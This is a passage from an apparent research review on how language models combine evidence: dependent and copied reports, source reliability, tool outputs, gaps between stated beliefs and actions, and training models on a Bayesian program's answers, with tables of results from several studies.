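1. A hidden state is either 0 or 1. The probability that it is 1 starts at 25%, 50% or 75%.
2. Each of two sources has its own reading of the state, which may be wrong.
3. Each source issues three reports. A report states the source's reading, but sometimes flips it by mistake.
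4. The model sees all six reports, which source each came from, and all the probabilities involved. It then states the probability that the hidden state is 1.

The dependence δ is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. Changing δ changes only where errors come from, so a single report is right 65% of the time at every value. When δ is 0, the source is always right and errors arise separately in each report. When δ is 1, every report conveys its source accurately, but the source is right only 65% of the time.

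| δ | Source is right | Report flips the reading | Three agreeing reports are worth | Formula for averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When δ is 0.3, a source produces three reports of "1" 38.7% of the time if the state is 1 and 13.5% of the time if it is 0, a likelihood ratio of 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and three independent reports have a ratio of 6.4. Dividing the logarithm of 2.87 by the logarithm of 1.86 gives 1.70, so the three reports from one source carry as much evidence as 1.70 independent reports. The formula for averages gives slightly different values in the middle rows because it assumes normally distributed errors, not yes-or-no reports.

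If a source's reports split two to one, together they count as exactly one report for any δ below 1. Dependence therefore makes a source's reports count for less only when they agree.

### How the models weighed the reports

Shao and colleagues tested four commercial models on 2,976 of these problems, 744 at each level of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both run at a low reasoning setting, came within 0.001 of the exact probability on nearly every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 missed that range on two problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on one. The other two models ran with reasoning switched off and were much less accurate. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports were worth in their answers.

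| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it counted three restatements of one reading almost as three separate pieces of evidence. GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored the reports, and over half of its answers repeated the starting probability.

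Written calculation probably explains part of the difference between the models, as it did with the coins. Claude Haiku 5.5 could still write text before its answer. In a later run with instructions not to show reasoning, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told it to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as a single report that is right 65% of the time, and ignore the rest.

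The rule is exact at full dependence, where the later reports add no information, but at lower dependence it ignores some of the evidence. For example, if the two states are equally likely at the start, dependence is zero and all six reports are 1, the correct probability that the state is 1 is 97.6%, but the rule gives 77.5%.

The next table gives the results at zero dependence, where the rule performs worst. The error is the mean squared distance from the exact probability, and an answer matches the rule if it is within 0.001 of the rule's answer.

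| | Answers that matched the rule, out of 744 | Error without the instruction | Error with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | 0.079 | 0.065 |

The two models that followed instructions most closely worsened the most, and the model that followed them least closely was the only one to improve. An error of 0.044 is large because it means a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

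For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction changed from harmful to helpful as dependence rose.

| Claude Haiku 5.5 | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without the instruction | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Error with the instruction | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

### Why obeying the rule and gaining from it differ

Let d be the difference between a model's answer and the rule's answer. Then

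error with the instruction = rule's own error + average of d² + 2 × average of [d × (rule's answer − exact answer)]

The last term is negative when the model departs from the rule toward the exact answer. Following the rule closely only makes d small. The gain from the instruction is the model's original error minus the total, so it depends on how accurate the model was before the instruction.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost no error without the instruction. With it, they followed the rule perfectly, so their error rose to match the rule's error of 0.044. They did what the prompt told them to do, so this isn't a failure of reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 also followed the rule closely, so its error fell with the rule's as dependence rose, whereas it would have grown without the instruction.

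GPT-6 Luna hardly followed the rule. In 164 of its 165 matches, the rule's answer was the same as the starting probability, which this model tended to repeat anyway. When the two differed, it matched the rule in 1 of 415 cases. The instruction seems to have helped mainly by making it repeat the starting probability less often. When it departed from the rule, it also tended to move towards the exact answer, which kept its error at 0.065 instead of 0.078, the sum of the formula's first two terms. At higher levels of dependence, its improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

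The count-once rule treats every report from a known source as a copy, but a new measurement from the same instrument usually contains some new information. Taking the majority of each source's three reports and counting that once would have less than half the error at zero dependence (0.019). Shao and colleagues also tried telling models in a note that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that they should avoid overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but at full dependence it reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once rule.

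An agent rarely knows the dependence as precisely as these prompts stated it. When the prompts described the level of dependence only in words, Claude Opus 5.5 still gave three agreeing reports a sensible weight of 1.86 at δ = 0.3. A developer who doesn't know the dependence can run questions with known outcomes, with and without the instruction, and compare the Brier scores. On average, the difference between the scores equals the change in error, so the developer doesn't need the exact probabilities.

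### Exact copies

An exact copy of a report should add no evidence, however often it appears. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Copies or Sources?*, using reports from independent sensors and restatements of them. According to Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Gao, Li and colleagues found that models count a restated copy as a fraction of a new observation unless prompted otherwise. Shao and colleagues report that, in the same study, stating the sources could also reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

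*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. But reprints easily sway some models. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by one news report or by several identical ones from different invented outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
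|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The models could not have identified the claims as false, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The error is the rise in acceptance from the first column to the second. Much of that rise seems to come from the outlets' names. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

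A model told that all the reports are reprints of one story should accept a claim as often as it does after a single report. Telling the two smaller models this barely changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, accepting 64% of claims after one report but none after three reprints. The overcorrection was smaller when it could also answer "unsure", because it then accepted only 11% of claims after one report.

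Software can remove copies before the model sees them, but only if it detects them. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded. This is a problem for agents whose sub-agents summarise sources in their own words.

Repetition can also crowd out other evidence. Siboni and colleagues gave groups of agents puzzles in which every agent knew the same misleading facts, and each fact needed to correct them was known to only one agent. In groups of 64, an average of 41 copies of each shared fact were sent to every agent in each round. A program that delivered only the facts an agent lacked, once per round and without the senders' opinions, kept the accuracy of Qwen3-8B groups at 80% to 86%. When the program delivered every copy, accuracy in groups of 16 and 32 fell to between 42% and 53% across two models.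 Because the puzzles were designed so that the shared facts favoured a wrong answer, repeating shared facts would probably reduce accuracy less in ordinary tasks.

### Recognising a better or separate source without using it

Models may fail to discount reports that share a source because they don't notice the shared source, or because they notice it but don't use that information when they answer. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested the same distinction for a source's reliability. The researchers gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In one prompt the model said which source had the better record, and in a separate prompt it chose which report to believe. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

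If the reports are otherwise equally good, the better record should decide the choice, so the swap should change the choice by 100 percentage points. The last column, which comes from a different set of scenarios, shows how much choices changed when the reports came from separate original observations instead of a shared one.

| | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping the records, points | Effect of separate observations, points |
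|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified which source had the better record, but this had no effect on its choices. Shao and colleagues cite a similar result in medicine from Krishna and colleagues (2026), who found that models could identify several studies as coming from the same trial and still give them too much weight.

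A model's response to shared ancestry depends heavily on how the scenario presents it. GPT-6 Sol has a low figure in the last column, but in a simpler test, where two messengers passed on either one original observation or two separate ones, this difference changed its choices by 42 points. Qwen3.5-27B showed a sensible pattern in that test. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2 points, adding a second messenger with the same observation changed them by 6, and giving that messenger a separate observation changed them by 59.

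Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use information they already had. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a ledger made no clear further difference, as with the assay agents. Adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never rose above 1 point, although the rule made the model respond more to whether reports came from separate observations.

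## Decisions that do not follow the stated belief

Qwen3.8-27B could identify the more reliable of two sources and still choose between their reports as if it could not. Similarly, a model can give a probability for a claim and then act in a way that doesn't match it. Most of the experiments so far infer a belief from one kind of answer, so it matters whether the agent's decisions also depend on that belief.

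### A tool's answer and the model's own odds

Kawada and Kellis, in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers before and after seeing an answer from a tool or a user. One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, with a calculator that reports 137. They found that the odds of the proposed answer against the correct one roughly follow a simple law:

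final odds = (earlier odds)^w × push

The earlier odds are the model's odds without the report, and the push is how strongly the report favours the answer it gives. For a Bayesian, w is 1 and the push is the likelihood ratio. If w is below 1, the model gives its earlier belief less weight than a Bayesian would.

Suppose the model starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of 127, and the report pushes the odds towards 137 by a factor of 20. A Bayesian would still favour 127 by 2.5 to 1. With w at 0.4, the model's starting odds shrink to 4.8 to 1, so after the report it favours 137 by 4.2 to 1.

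Kawada and Kellis measured w by showing each model several wrong answers to the same problem and fitting a line to the final log-odds against the earlier log-odds. The slope of that line is w, and for arithmetic it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine open models they tested.

| Model | w, all reports | w, report from a tool | w, report from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
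| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

It may be reasonable for a model to discount its earlier belief somewhat. The model's most common wrong answer started with a higher probability than the correct one on 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, depending on the model, and a model whose quick answers are overconfident should not trust them fully. But that doesn't explain why every model discounted its own view more when the number came from a tool. If a tool is more reliable, its report should push the model's belief further, but the earlier belief is just as good whoever sends the report.

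The median push from a tool was also large, between 16 and 36 in natural logarithms. A calculator that is right 99% of the time, and whose errors are spread evenly over 1,000 wrong values, would justify a push of 11.5.

### A second report and an exact copy

When a second report arrives, the first is already part of the model's earlier odds, so the law shrinks it too. If two independent reports of 137 each have a push of 20, a Bayesian multiplies them to get 400. With w at 0.4, the model gets 20^0.4 × 20, or about 66. The original odds of 50 to 1 for 127 shrink twice, leaving 1.9 to 1. The model therefore favours 137 by 35 to 1, whereas a Bayesian would favour it by 8 to 1. The model gives too little weight to the agreement between the reports, but too much weight to the reports relative to its original belief.

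Kawada and Kellis tested this on 300 problems per model. As the law predicts, a second report that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and later reports counted for more than earlier ones. The law predicted the size of the effect only roughly. Seven of the nine models discounted the first report less than predicted, and the two largest Llamas discounted it more.

The law fails for exact copies of a tool message. Eight copies moved the log-odds between 18% less and 27% more than a single copy did. The experiment didn't include a noisy tool, so it is unclear whether models would also discount a re-test that returned the same reading, even though that would be new evidence.

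### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Logic puzzles most clearly separated a model's judgement of an answer from its use of that answer. In these puzzles, the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve open models true-or-false assignments that broke at least one condition. In one prompt, the model judged the assignment, with room to work through it. In another, the model had to solve the puzzle and received the same assignment from a tool or a user.

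Eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of the invalid assignments, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When the twelve models had to solve the puzzle, 93% to 100% of the time they answered with the assignments they had rejected, and both rates were 100% for Qwen3-32B.

There are several reasons not to read this as models knowingly giving wrong answers:

- The models needed written work to check well. When they had to give a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling valid assignments from invalid ones.
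- The prompts that allowed written work contained only invalid assignments, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored perfectly. A separate test on single conditions suggests that most of the models really could check them.
- A model that rejects an assignment may have nothing better to offer. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles by itself. In genetics puzzles, Gemma-4-31B gave its own solution after 80% of its rejections and Llama-3.3-70B after 62%.

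Letting the models reason before answering didn't by itself stop them from using wrong answers that they had rejected elsewhere. In physics and biology problems, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, but ten of the twelve used a median of 33 or fewer. Where the researchers could measure checking well enough, models used between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers that they had rejected elsewhere. Gemma-4-31B was the exception, using 45% of the wrong answers when its working was short and 21% when it was long. The models therefore usually seem to fail because they don't check before answering, and less often because they check and ignore the result.

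Asking the model afterwards doesn't reveal the belief it acted on. In one experiment, researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B so that it stopped accepting the proposed number on any of 60 problems. When asked just before answering, the model called the number correct on 58 of the 60, with or without the alteration, so this verdict didn't predict its answer. When asked after answering, the altered model called all 60 incorrect, which matched the answers it had just given.

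### Answering a question that nobody can answer

A decision can also change a lot while the stated probability hardly moves. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web for information up to the present, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The price ended higher in half of the 40 cases.

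| What the model saw | How often it chose to answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

From the first row to the third, the average distance between the stated probability and 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

The panel had a large effect on whether models answered but a small one on what they believed, so an audit of their probabilities alone would have missed most of the change. Aggarwal calls every answer a commitment, even one of 52%, which makes the behaviour sound bolder than it was. A model that believes 55% and answers 55% is consistent, and with the full panel, models gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50% in only 7.5% of cases.

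The answers that models gave also scored worse than always answering 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.25. When they put the chance of a rise at 55% to 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time. These poor results may partly be bad luck, because the models tended to agree with each other and the 257 answers covered at most 40 cases, some of which may share the same market movements.

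In a further experiment with 24 events, models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. When Aggarwal replaced every number in the full panel with one from another date, they still answered 36.8% of the time. The mistake was to treat either version of the full panel as a reason to answer, since even real indicators hardly predict prices. Responding similarly to both versions was not itself a mistake, because the models couldn't have detected the false numbers. Seven models also answered more often as the number of indicators rose, from 0% of the time with none to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven. This is almost the reverse of sample-size neglect, because the models responded to the quantity of data regardless of its relevance to the question.

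The average covers large differences between models. Replacing the short panel with the full one raised the rate from 4% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0% to 46% in Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek V3.2 and two Grok models never answered, while two OpenAI models and Gemma nearly always did. These patterns may not be stable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 never answered in another set of questions about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather, which had shorter panels.

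The models could recognise that the question was unpredictable. Instructing them to classify the question before acting reduced the rate of answering from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. Once a model had written that the outcome was unpredictable, it answered anyway in only 4 of 910 cases. As with the coin counts, a judgement affected the model's decision much more once the model had written it down.

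Aggarwal also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then declined all 40 original questions, but the training did not work when the required format left no room to reason.

### Playing against an opponent

Games let researchers measure how much a model loses by not acting on its beliefs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two actions, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden player. They trained simple linear models to predict hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card, from the language model's internal activity. They called these predictions internal beliefs and compared them with the model's answers to questions about the same facts. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the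 answers in four of the five tasks. The exception was guessing a secret word, where they had to use a cruder method to read the internal activity.

In the two-action games, the researchers calculated the best action given each belief. Playing that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, but choosing the best action given its internal belief would have achieved nearly all of the rest.

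It is less certain that the language model held this belief in any useful sense. The linear models learned from the true answers, so they may extract information that the language model never uses. A similar predictor given only the game record estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well, because the strategy is close to the share of times the opponent chose each action. The stated beliefs are better evidence of a gap between belief and decision. They were less accurate than the linear models' estimates, but acting on them would also have earned more than the language models' own play.

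Part of the loss came from the models' preference for the label "A". They often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was called "A", but a much lower one when it was called "B". Stating the internal belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise earnings. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

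The models also became worse at updating as the games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared the log-odds updates in the models' internal beliefs with the correct updates. In the two-action games, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and the word game, it fell that far in only three turns. The models underreacted late in a game, whereas models in the biochemical campaigns overreacted in every round. The two studies used different models and different ways of reading beliefs, so the tasks may not explain the contrast.

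In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about its opponent's hand in two-player poker with two calculations, one that used only the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the first, so it made too little use of how the opponent had played. The difference was small, at 0.014 on a measure that runs from 0 to about 1.

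The model made a larger error on the weakest hands, giving them a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones, so it changed its belief by nearly the same amount whether or not the opponent's action was revealing. Large updates can still leave a belief close to where it started if they mostly cancel, as they did with the biological hypotheses.

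### Reasoning and the gap between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, put a number on the mismatch. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They read its belief about its situation from its internal activity, inferred from its choices how much it valued each position, and calculated

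gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

Both terms use the model's own belief and values, so an agent with a false belief can still have a gap of zero if it acts consistently. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The belief became harder to read after reasoning, and its most probable position was correct 13% of the time, down from 35%. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the action more consistent with the belief without making the belief more precise.

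The size of this improvement is uncertain because the inferred values explained the model's choices poorly. They correctly predicted 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose an action. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, so reasoning text written late in a decision may describe a choice the model has already made. Changes in the model's reported beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

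### When a stated probability is good enough

Stated probabilities are still useful, especially in stronger models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the probability reflected all the information the model had about the patient, adding the decision would not improve predictions of who had the condition. It did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, but it reduced the prediction error by an average of only about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

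In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in kidney disease screening, a social deduction game and the forecasting of social science experiments. The questions asked for probabilities or for decisions that depended on them. For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single underlying belief from all but one of a model's answers and used it to predict the remaining answer. In the best models, one stated probability predicted the remaining answer over 90% as well as the belief inferred from all the other answers. Beliefs and choices also matched fairly closely in the biochemical campaigns.

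Weaker models acted less consistently on their stated probabilities. An instruction to act above a probability of 33%, a penalty twice as large for a missed case as for a false alarm, and a bet that pays two to one should all lead to the same decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet. This could be risk aversion, but it means that a model that states 40% can act under one description and not under another. The effect was mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder show.

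The probability a model states in a fresh session can also differ from the belief behind a particular decision. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning they wrote each time. The probabilities usually predicted decisions better when both came from the same reasoning.

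The probability a strong model states when asked may be a good guide to what it tends to believe but still not determine an agent's next action. To test for overreaction, researchers should ask for the probability in the same run, before the decision, then change the evidence and see whether the decision changes too. They should also do a run without the question, because writing down a judgement can change what the model does next.

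## Training a model on the answers of a Bayesian

When a program can calculate the correct belief, a model can learn by copying the program's answers. (Ibis0 learned from the outcomes of experiments instead.) Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a task in which the model recommends flights.

### Five rounds of flights

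In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. It recommends one to a simulated user, who then tells it which flight they prefer. The model has to infer the user's tastes from these choices.

Each user has a fixed preference for each of the four features, from −1 (strongly prefers low values) to 1 (strongly prefers high values) in steps of 0.5. The user always chooses the flight with the highest score:

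score = sum of (preference × feature value) over the four features

Five possible preferences for each of four features give 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who doesn't care about any feature. A program called the Bayesian Assistant tracks all 624 possible users, treating them as equally likely at first. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently. It then recommends the flight with the highest score under the average of the remaining preferences.

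After each round, the researchers tested the recommendations on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing is right a third of the time. The Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most language models barely improved. The best of them, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45% to 58%, so after five rounds it was only as accurate as the Assistant was after one. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37% even after thirty rounds.

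Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations. In one version, oracle teaching, the recommendation was always the flight the user would choose. In the other, Bayesian teaching, the recommendations came from the Assistant and were often wrong in the early rounds. Both versions included the user's real choice after each recommendation. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

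| | No extra training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Both kinds of training taught the models to use later rounds, but the Assistant's fallible guesses taught them more than the correct answers did.

### Why a wrong guess can teach more than the right answer

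Suppose that after two rounds, 60% of the users who fit the evidence so far would choose flight A, 30% flight B and 10% flight C. The training data for a model that learns from correct answers then contain A in six out of ten such cases and B or C in the rest, and nothing in the text explains the difference. The Assistant always gives the same recommendation for the same evidence, so its answers are examples of a consistent rule for turning evidence into a recommendation.

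With unlimited examples, a model trained on the correct answers would also learn the 60%, 30% and 10%, because it would see the answers at those frequencies. A few thousand conversations may be too few. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples. If that also holds for oracle teaching, the noise in the correct answers can't be the whole explanation. They hypothesize that training on the Assistant's guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain when it has little evidence.

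They used Gemma to rule out two simpler explanations. One is that any wrong answers would help, by keeping the model from memorising its training data. But when they replaced 40% of the correct answers (roughly the Assistant's error rate) with random wrong ones, the trained model reached only 45%, because random mistakes, unlike the Assistant's, don't follow from the evidence.

The other explanation is that Gemma learns a correct prior from the Assistant, which assumes that all types of user are equally common, as they are in this experiment. Qiu and colleagues tested the Assistant with two wrong priors, one taken from Gemma's own assumptions about travellers and one opposite to them. Models trained on its answers then reached 71% and 66%, compared with 76% for the correct prior. The prior therefore matters, but even with the worst one, Gemma did better than when it was trained on the correct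 answers, which got it to 61%.

### Whether the trained model has Bayesian beliefs

van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, write that models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". Good recommendations don't prove this, because a model could learn to imitate the Assistant without representing what the user wants. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, looked for beliefs inside the same trained models, mainly the two versions of Gemma.

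The Bayes-trained version gave the same final recommendation as the Assistant 84% of the time, and the oracle-trained version did so 69% of the time. The researchers also trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict the Assistant's belief about each preference from Gemma's internal activity. Gemma processes text in 42 successive layers. The probes recovered nothing useful up to about layer 15, but the beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25. The best probe score was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained version and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one, where 0 is a perfect match with the Assistant and a probe with no information scores about 0.66.

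A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed Gemma's beliefs. They averaged its activity over the 500 examples in which the Assistant was most confident of a particular preference, such as one for short flights. They blended this average into the activity on a new case, across eight layers and 33 tokens. If Gemma's recommendation depends on these beliefs, it should change whenever the Assistant's would under the new belief, and otherwise stay the same. The score is the average of the success rates in these two situations, so a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5.

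The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained version 0.52. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayes-trained version, because the researchers chose the layers and tokens to suit it.

The next experiment exchanged beliefs between the two versions. The oracle-trained version's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when it received the Bayes-trained version's beliefs, and the Bayes-trained version's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when it received the oracle-trained version's. If the two differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the better beliefs should have raised the oracle-trained version's score to 0.77. The exchange closed only about a third of that gap, which suggests that Bayesian teaching also changes how the model turns a belief into a recommendation. But the two versions may also encode the same belief differently, in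 which case the exchange would lose some of the effect.

In another test, which avoids that problem, the researchers chose flights by applying the Assistant's exact rule to the beliefs that the probes had read from each version. This raised the Bayes-trained version's agreement with the Assistant only from 84% to 86%, so it already used its beliefs about as well as possible. The oracle-trained version's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had information about the user that it wasn't using.

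The trained model probably works out most of its belief afresh from the whole conversation, as Li and colleagues proposed for the coin flips, rather than keeping a running belief that it revises after each round. When the researchers restricted each recommendation to drawing only on the latest feedback, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. It fell only to 68% when the last recommendation could draw directly on all the earlier rounds but the recommendations in between could not use the feedback.

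Changing the beliefs worked less well in Llama and hardly at all in Qwen. Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preferences, then calculated recommendations from the ratings. After Bayesian teaching, these recommendations were 72% accurate for Gemma and Llama but 36% accurate for Qwen, about the same as before training. Qwen's direct recommendations, however, had risen to 68% accuracy. Qwen may have learned to recommend flights without forming a belief that it can report.

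### Training beliefs without improving decisions

A model can also make worse recommendations than its stated beliefs support. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the Assistant's best estimate of the user's preferences, recommendations calculated from its stated beliefs were 79% accurate, but the recommendations it made itself were only 55% accurate. Training on both the estimates and the recommendations brought both figures to nearly 80%.

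*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in three other tasks. Qwen3-8B estimated a probability from a table of 300 past cases, a description of the weather or a doctor's notes. It also decided whether to act, for example by issuing a hail warning, given the penalties for a false alarm and a missed case. The researchers knew the exact probability each time and trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded good probabilities, good decisions or both.

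Rewarding the model only for its probabilities improved them, but its decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Rewarding only decisions improved the decisions but left the probabilities almost as bad as before. The model seems to have learned to choose actions directly from the evidence, because much of the benefit disappeared when it had to state a probability first. Training on a mixture of both kinds of question improved both probabilities and decisions, whether or not the model stated a probability before deciding.

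### Households, executives and two kinds of news

The Kalman filter is a standard way to combine an earlier estimate with new measurements whose errors follow a bell curve. It takes a weighted average in which more precise measurements get more weight. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, added two possible errors to the formula and called the result a Behavioral Kalman Filter:

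new forecast = a × old forecast + b × individual news + c × aggregate news + d × (individual news × aggregate news)

In their rational version, a, b and c add up to 1 and d is zero. A nonzero d means that the effect of one piece of news depends on the other.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were told to act as the head of a household forecasting its income or as a chief executive forecasting profits. The old forecast was always 3%. The individual news was a 5% rise or fall in the person's income or the firm's performance, and the aggregate news was a 5% rise or fall in national economic growth. The table shows the fitted weights for households, based on 30 answers to each combination.

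| Household | Old forecast (a) | Individual news (b) | Aggregate news (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o and Gemini gave individual news more weight than aggregate news. DeepSeek weighted the two almost equally as a household but not as an executive (0.57 against 0.49). GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave aggregate news more weight as executives than as households. In most cases d was slightly negative.

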